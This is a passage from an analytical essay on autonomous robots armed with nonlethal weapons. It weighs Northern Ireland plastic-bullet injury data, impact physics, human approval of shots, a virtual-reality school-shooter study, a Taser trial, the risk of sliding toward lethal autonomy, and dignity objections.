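The average combines two kinds of bullet with different death rates. British Irish Rights Watch's *Plastic Bullets* (2005), a report by a group that opposes these weapons, calculates one death for every 18,611 rubber bullets fired and one for every 4,928 plastic ones, although the plastic bullets were supposed to be safer. The comparison is rough, because only three people died from rubber bullets and the security forces used the two types mostly in different years.

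Injuries were much more common than deaths. In one week of July 1996, the security forces fired 8,165 plastic bullets, and doctors at six hospitals treated 155 people for plastic bullet wounds, about one person for every 53 rounds. The doctors admitted 42 of these patients, and nobody died.

These rates give a rough idea of what a careless robot would do. In the earlier invented example, the depot's robot wrongly fired at 20 people a day. With one round for each:

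shots at innocent people: 20 × 365 = 7,300 a year

deaths: 7,300 ÷ 7,300 ≈ 1 a year

people needing hospital treatment: 7,300 ÷ 53 ≈ 138 a year

The real numbers could be much higher or lower. Many of the rounds fired in Northern Ireland missed, while a robot that aims well would hit more people but might hit them more often in the thigh. Modern ammunition also differs from the bullets used then. Still, the calculation shows why it isn't enough that almost everyone would survive one mistake, since a robot that fires without human approval can repeat a mistake thousands of times.

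### How range and point of impact change the harm

In the studies that Haar and colleagues reviewed, 261 of 310 eye injuries caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. Head and neck wounds caused about half of the deaths. Only one death resulted from a limb wound, a severe knee injury that let air into the bloodstream and on to the lung.

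Range matters because air slows the projectile. Its energy depends on the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A ball that has lost 30% of its speed has lost about half of its energy. British Irish Rights Watch lists the 17 deaths in Northern Ireland and gives the range for 13 of them. Eleven of those 13 people were 20 yards (18 m) or less from the gun. Guidelines for plastic bullets set 20 yards as the minimum distance, but a soldier killed a ten-year-old boy from 40 yards. The list gives the location of the wound for 16 of the victims, all of whom were hit in the head or chest.

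The area of impact also matters. A US Army pilot study in 1977 found that severe damage was highly likely above about 120 joules, but Lethal in Disguise point out that the tests used rubber balls about an inch wide. A small, fast pellet can enter the body with far less energy. Compare a birdshot pellet 3 mm wide as it leaves the gun with a hypothetical 40 mm sponge round that hits with the full 120 joules:

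birdshot pellet: 8 J ÷ 0.07 cm² ≈ 114 J/cm²

sponge round: 120 J ÷ 12.6 cm² ≈ 9.5 J/cm²

The pellet has one fifteenth of the sponge round's energy, but concentrates it about 12 times as much. It can pierce skin or an eye, while the sponge round is more likely to cause a bruise or fracture. A buyer who sets only a maximum energy for the robot's rounds could still get ammunition that is very dangerous. Rounds that scatter several projectiles caused 96% of the eye injuries in the newer studies, so the commander could avoid much of that risk by loading rounds that fire only one.

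Automation could make individual shots safer. People under stress aim worse and misjudge distances. Of the injuries that the doctors treated in July 1996, 39% were to the head, neck, chest or abdomen, although the guidelines called for aiming low. A robot with a rangefinder can hold fire whenever the target is outside the safe range of distances, and stress doesn't affect it.

Even so, keeping shots within the safe range can leave less time for human supervision. According to Lethal in Disguise, sponge rounds have a minimum range of 10 to 15 m and are effective up to 50 m. When a man ran at the depot's robot from 25 m away, it fired at 10 m, which is too close for some of these rounds. If the commander moves the firing line out to 15 m, the shot is safer, but the guard has 2 seconds to stop it instead of 3.

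The rangefinder could also block shots that the guard had approved, so it isn't a reason to leave her out. Requiring her approval also means that if someone is hurt, she already knows about the shot and can send help. In seven of the studies that Haar and colleagues reviewed, delays in medical care contributed to worse outcomes.

### Can a robot afford to wait?

A guard who thinks a man is reaching for a pistol may shoot him before she is sure. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who developed the ethical governor, argued that a robot need not do this. It has no right of self-defence, so its designers can program it to hold fire when its sensor data are ambiguous and accept that it may be destroyed if holding fire turns out to be a mistake.

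Kogut and Drymon, who built the Navy's paintball gun, claimed only that a robot keeps troops out of danger, not that it would wait longer before firing. Their software had no rule that made it wait. A robot holds fire only if someone programs it to, and a commander who cares more about the supplies than about trespassers could program it to shoot at once.

The larger weakness in this argument is that the guard in the control room isn't in danger either. She can also watch the man for another ten seconds and find out that he was reaching for a phone. The robot can wait because no guard is within the man's range, which is also true under remote control. If the robot can wait, she usually has time to approve the shot. The case for leaving her out is better when the radio link fails, or when waiting puts somebody else at risk.

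In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch replied to Arkin that a machine without fear also lacks compassion. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds of their own people, and a government that used robots would not have to worry about such refusals. The group was writing about lethal weapons, but the point also applies to tear gas. A guard whose orders allow her to fire may still let a crying teenager climb back over the fence, but a robot will do so only if someone foresaw the situation.

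An experiment with virtual robots offers some evidence about cases in which waiting does harm. McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, asked 150 male volunteers, mostly in their twenties, to play the role of a school shooter. Each wore a headset and moved through a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students carried out a massacre in 1999. He had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he could.

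In most conditions, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way without firing anything. They either followed him at a distance of 5 m or raced to where software predicted he would be five seconds later. They distracted him by their presence alone, with flashing lights and a siren, or with lights, siren and puffs of smoke. The researchers dropped two of the six combinations of movement and distraction because volunteers in pilot tests had rarely noticed the robot. Each remaining group had 30 people.

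| What the robots did | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | |
| Raced ahead, no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 | −9% |
| Raced ahead with lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Followed with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Raced ahead with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The smoke probably made the most difference. Among robots that raced ahead, adding smoke to the lights and siren cut the number of victims by 36%, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding only lights and a siren had no clear effect. Racing ahead seemed to work better than following, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

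The 47% drop is less certain than it looks. McClurg and Wagner describe the group without robots both as part of this study and as coming from an earlier one. If those volunteers came from the earlier study, people weren't randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The virtual robots also had perfect sensors and no delays.

The experiment is only weak evidence about soldiers. A trained attacker might ignore or destroy the robot, and attackers may come in groups. Smoke could also hinder people trying to escape, a problem the researchers want to study next. More importantly, the simulation's surveillance cameras identified the shooter for the robots, so they never had to tell him apart from a frightened student. The experiment had no group in which a person controlled the robots, so it can't show that autonomy saved anyone.

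But it does suggest that a robot can disrupt an armed attack without shooting at anybody. If the depot's robot chose the wrong person, a few seconds of siren and smoke would usually harm him less than a rubber ball would. A commander who wants the robot to act when nobody can approve a shot could therefore start with distractions and leave the launcher locked.

### Does a milder weapon make force milder?

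Nonlethal weapons reduce harm if people use them instead of something worse. A guard who has only a rifle may kill an attacker whom a sponge round would have stopped. But if the guard would otherwise have walked over and asked someone what he was doing, firing a sponge round at him does more harm.

In Northern Ireland, rubber and plastic bullets seem to have both replaced live fire and added to the shooting. The British government introduced them as an alternative to live ammunition against people throwing stones and petrol bombs, and they probably saved some lives in that role. But the security forces fired 8,165 plastic bullets in one week. They would hardly have fired that many live rounds at rioters, so most of those plastic bullets can't have replaced live ones. British Irish Rights Watch reports that the police and army fired none between September 2002 and July 2005, although they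 still had them. The police chief said in 2004 that he meant to keep them for cases where the only alternative was live fire. How often nonlethal weapons are used therefore also depends on orders and the political situation.

A trial in the City of London tested the effect of carrying such a weapon more directly. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers randomly assigned 400 police shifts to include an officer with a visible Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues report in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* that officers with Tasers used force 48% more often, and officers who worked alongside them without a Taser used force 19% more often.

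Most of the extra force did not involve electric shocks. According to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher worked, officers drew the Taser nine times and fired it twice in 5,981 incidents over the year. "Force" in the trial also included handcuffs, physical restraint and CS spray. The researchers suspect a "weapons effect", in which seeing a weapon makes some people more aggressive and the police respond with more force. They didn't measure what anyone was thinking, so this explanation is a guess. Injuries to suspects and complaints did not increase.

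The evidence on assaults is weak. People assaulted officers six times on shifts with Tasers and three times on the others, and the researchers consider this doubling significant because assaults are rare. But if nine assaults fell at random between two equal sets of shifts, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time.

In PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that the City of London force is unusual, with fewer than 700 officers, and that other forces deal with several thousand incidents a day. These differences are a good reason not to expect exactly 48% elsewhere, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because random assignment makes it unlikely that officers with Tasers just happened to work rougher shifts.

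Lucy D'Orsi, who spoke for police chiefs on these weapons, said that in 85% of cases the mere presence of a Taser ended an incident quickly without force, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. That figure has no comparison group, and some of those incidents would have ended peacefully anyway. It could still be consistent with the trial's result, because wearing a Taser on every patrol may make ordinary encounters more tense even if pointing one at a violent man calms him down.

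The trial's findings apply only partly to robots. The depot's robot can't feel threatened or lose its temper, so it may not respond to aggression from the person at the fence with more of its own. But if the person resists more, the robot has only its siren and launcher, whereas a police officer can use handcuffs. The researchers suggested hiding Tasers from view. The depot could keep the launcher behind a panel until the second warning, although the launcher would then deter people less.

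Nobody appears to have tested whether removing human approval makes nonlethal force more frequent, but there is reason to expect that it would. A guard has to stop what she is doing to approve a shot, and she may have to explain it to her commander later. Both limit how often she fires. If the robot doesn't need approval, these limits disappear, and the number of shots depends on its settings and on how many people walk past.

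Poor injury records could hide such an increase. An official inspection of the Northern Ireland police counted 20 plastic bullet injuries from January to late August 1996, but the doctors had treated 155 people in one week of that period. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a review of eye injuries, warns that underreporting may contribute to "prolonged and increasingly liberal use" of these weapons. A robot's log would improve the records by including every shot, but someone would still have to find out what happened to the people it hit.

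### Is it a safe trial for lethal robots?

An army that hopes to use lethal autonomous weapons one day needs to know how often the software picks the wrong person. It seems better to learn this with rubber balls than with bullets. The commander could fix each fault as it appeared, and most of the people the robot hit by mistake would recover.

Critics reply that the hardware could become lethal long before the trial had shown that this was safe. On a robot such as MAARS, soldiers could swap sponge rounds for explosive grenades without changing the software. Labeling ammunition nonlethal isn't much protection either. Police in Kashmir load shotguns with metal birdshot made for hunting and call it nonlethal if they fire from more than 50 m away.

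The depot could reduce this risk by buying a launcher that physically can't fire anything more dangerous, such as a compressed-air gun for light plastic balls. This would be more reliable than an order not to load grenades. But someone could still install the targeting software on a robot with a rifle. A guard who has spent two years watching a robot choose its own targets may then find it strange to go back to approving each shot, even though the weapon is deadlier.

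Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued in "*Hands up, don't shoot!*" (2016) that a robot using force for the police might learn to recognise raised hands but would struggle with the other judgments the law requires, such as whether someone is a threat and whether force is necessary. He called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against people, whether or not it is lethal. Amnesty International had similarly argued in 2015 that a ban on autonomous weapons should include nonlethal ones, since they can also kill and would appeal to police.

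It also matters who would be shot at during the trial. The volunteers in the virtual-reality experiment had read a consent form, could leave at any time and still be paid, and were protected by an ethics board. People at a protest or under military occupation have none of these protections. The Israeli army tried its turrets in Hebron on Palestinians, who can't vote for the government that controls that army, which makes it easier for officials to accept mistakes there that they wouldn't accept at home.

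The trial might not answer the most important questions. If the robot makes no mistakes in *n* similar cases, a rule of thumb puts its highest plausible error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the robot shoots fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering people, the army would need about 3,000 surrenders without a mistake. If one intruder a month surrenders at the depot, that would take 250 years. The army could stage surrenders with actors instead, but then it wouldn't need to test the robot by letting it shoot at real trespassers.

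The army could also disconnect the trigger. The robot would patrol as usual and record each time it would have fired, while a guard made the real decisions. The army could then compare the robot's choices with the guard's. Such a test would reveal the same electricians wrongly chosen as targets, without hurting any of them. It would not show how people react after the robot has shot at them, but that gap is too small to justify experimenting on strangers.

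### What would show a slide towards lethal autonomy?

A slide from nonlethal to lethal autonomy would require changing both the ammunition and who approves the shot, but either can change without the other. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The robot became a lethal weapon within hours, but people still made the decision to use it. If the Israeli army put live rounds in its turrets while soldiers continued to pick each target, again only the ammunition would change.

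Such changes aren't inevitable. In November 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests.

If a country allowed robots to fire rubber balls by themselves and later allowed them to fire bullets, that would not prove that the first decision led to the second, because a government keen on autonomy might have done both anyway. Lethal weapons can also become autonomous without any nonlethal stage, as the Phalanx gun did on Navy ships more than 40 years ago.

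Better evidence would come from the documents behind the decision. If the officials who approved a lethal robot cited the rubber-ball robot's safety record, reused its software, and cut the number of guards because the earlier robot had needed so few, that would show that the first robot had made the second easier to approve. Researchers could also compare similar armies to see whether those with autonomous nonlethal robots adopted lethal ones sooner. If they didn't, or if the limits on ammunition and approval lasted through a war, the fear that nonlethal robots lead to lethal ones would look exaggerated.

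Nobody can make that comparison yet because no case of even the first step is publicly confirmed. An army that wanted to reassure critics could publish each change to a robot's permitted ammunition or approval rules, which would make the evidence easier to collect.

### Does the dignity objection apply when nobody dies?

Some critics would object to the robot even if it made no mistakes and carried only nonlethal weapons. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a machine should not have the power to decide who lives. A machine treats a person as a target that fits a description, so the person cannot hope for mercy as they could from a human. Asaro argued in 2012 that taking a life lawfully requires a human to consider whether it is justified.

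The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow based a related argument on respect. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he suggested that even enemies in war owe each other some recognition as human beings, and that having a machine do the killing may deny them that recognition. He acknowledged that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, so the objection could weaken as people get used to such machines.

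These arguments are somewhat weaker when the weapon is a rubber ball. Much of the horror of "death by algorithm" comes from its finality, and the decision to shoot the electrician is less final because he can still complain, see the robot's log and demand an apology.

Heyns nevertheless thought part of the objection remained. In a 2016 article on policing, he argued that fully autonomous weapons threaten bodily integrity and dignity as well as life, and should have no role in law enforcement. Human Rights Watch similarly objected in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points. This objection is about how the machine decides, so it doesn't depend on whether the person survives.

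Under human rights law, force can also violate dignity without causing serious injury. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that police officers had degraded two young men by slapping each of them once in a police station. The slaps did little physical damage, but the men's conduct hadn't made force necessary. The ruling supports the view that shooting someone with a rubber ball can degrade them as well as hurt them, but it doesn't show that a necessary shot becomes degrading because a machine fired it without human approval.

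The dignity objection can also apply too broadly. Razor wire can injure trespassers without anyone considering them as individuals, but few people would call it an affront to dignity. A human decision doesn't guarantee respect, since a guard can shoot a man because she despises him. Defenders of the robot could say that it at least applies the same rules to everyone.

But unlike razor wire, the robot follows a particular man, classifies him and uses pain to make him obey, and he has no way to explain that he is looking for his daughter. The objection is therefore weaker for a robot that only sounds a siren, and stronger for one that shoots people who are leaving or can't understand the warning. The depot could answer much of the objection by letting the man speak to a guard over the robot's loudspeaker before any shot, but that guard could then also decide whether to fire.
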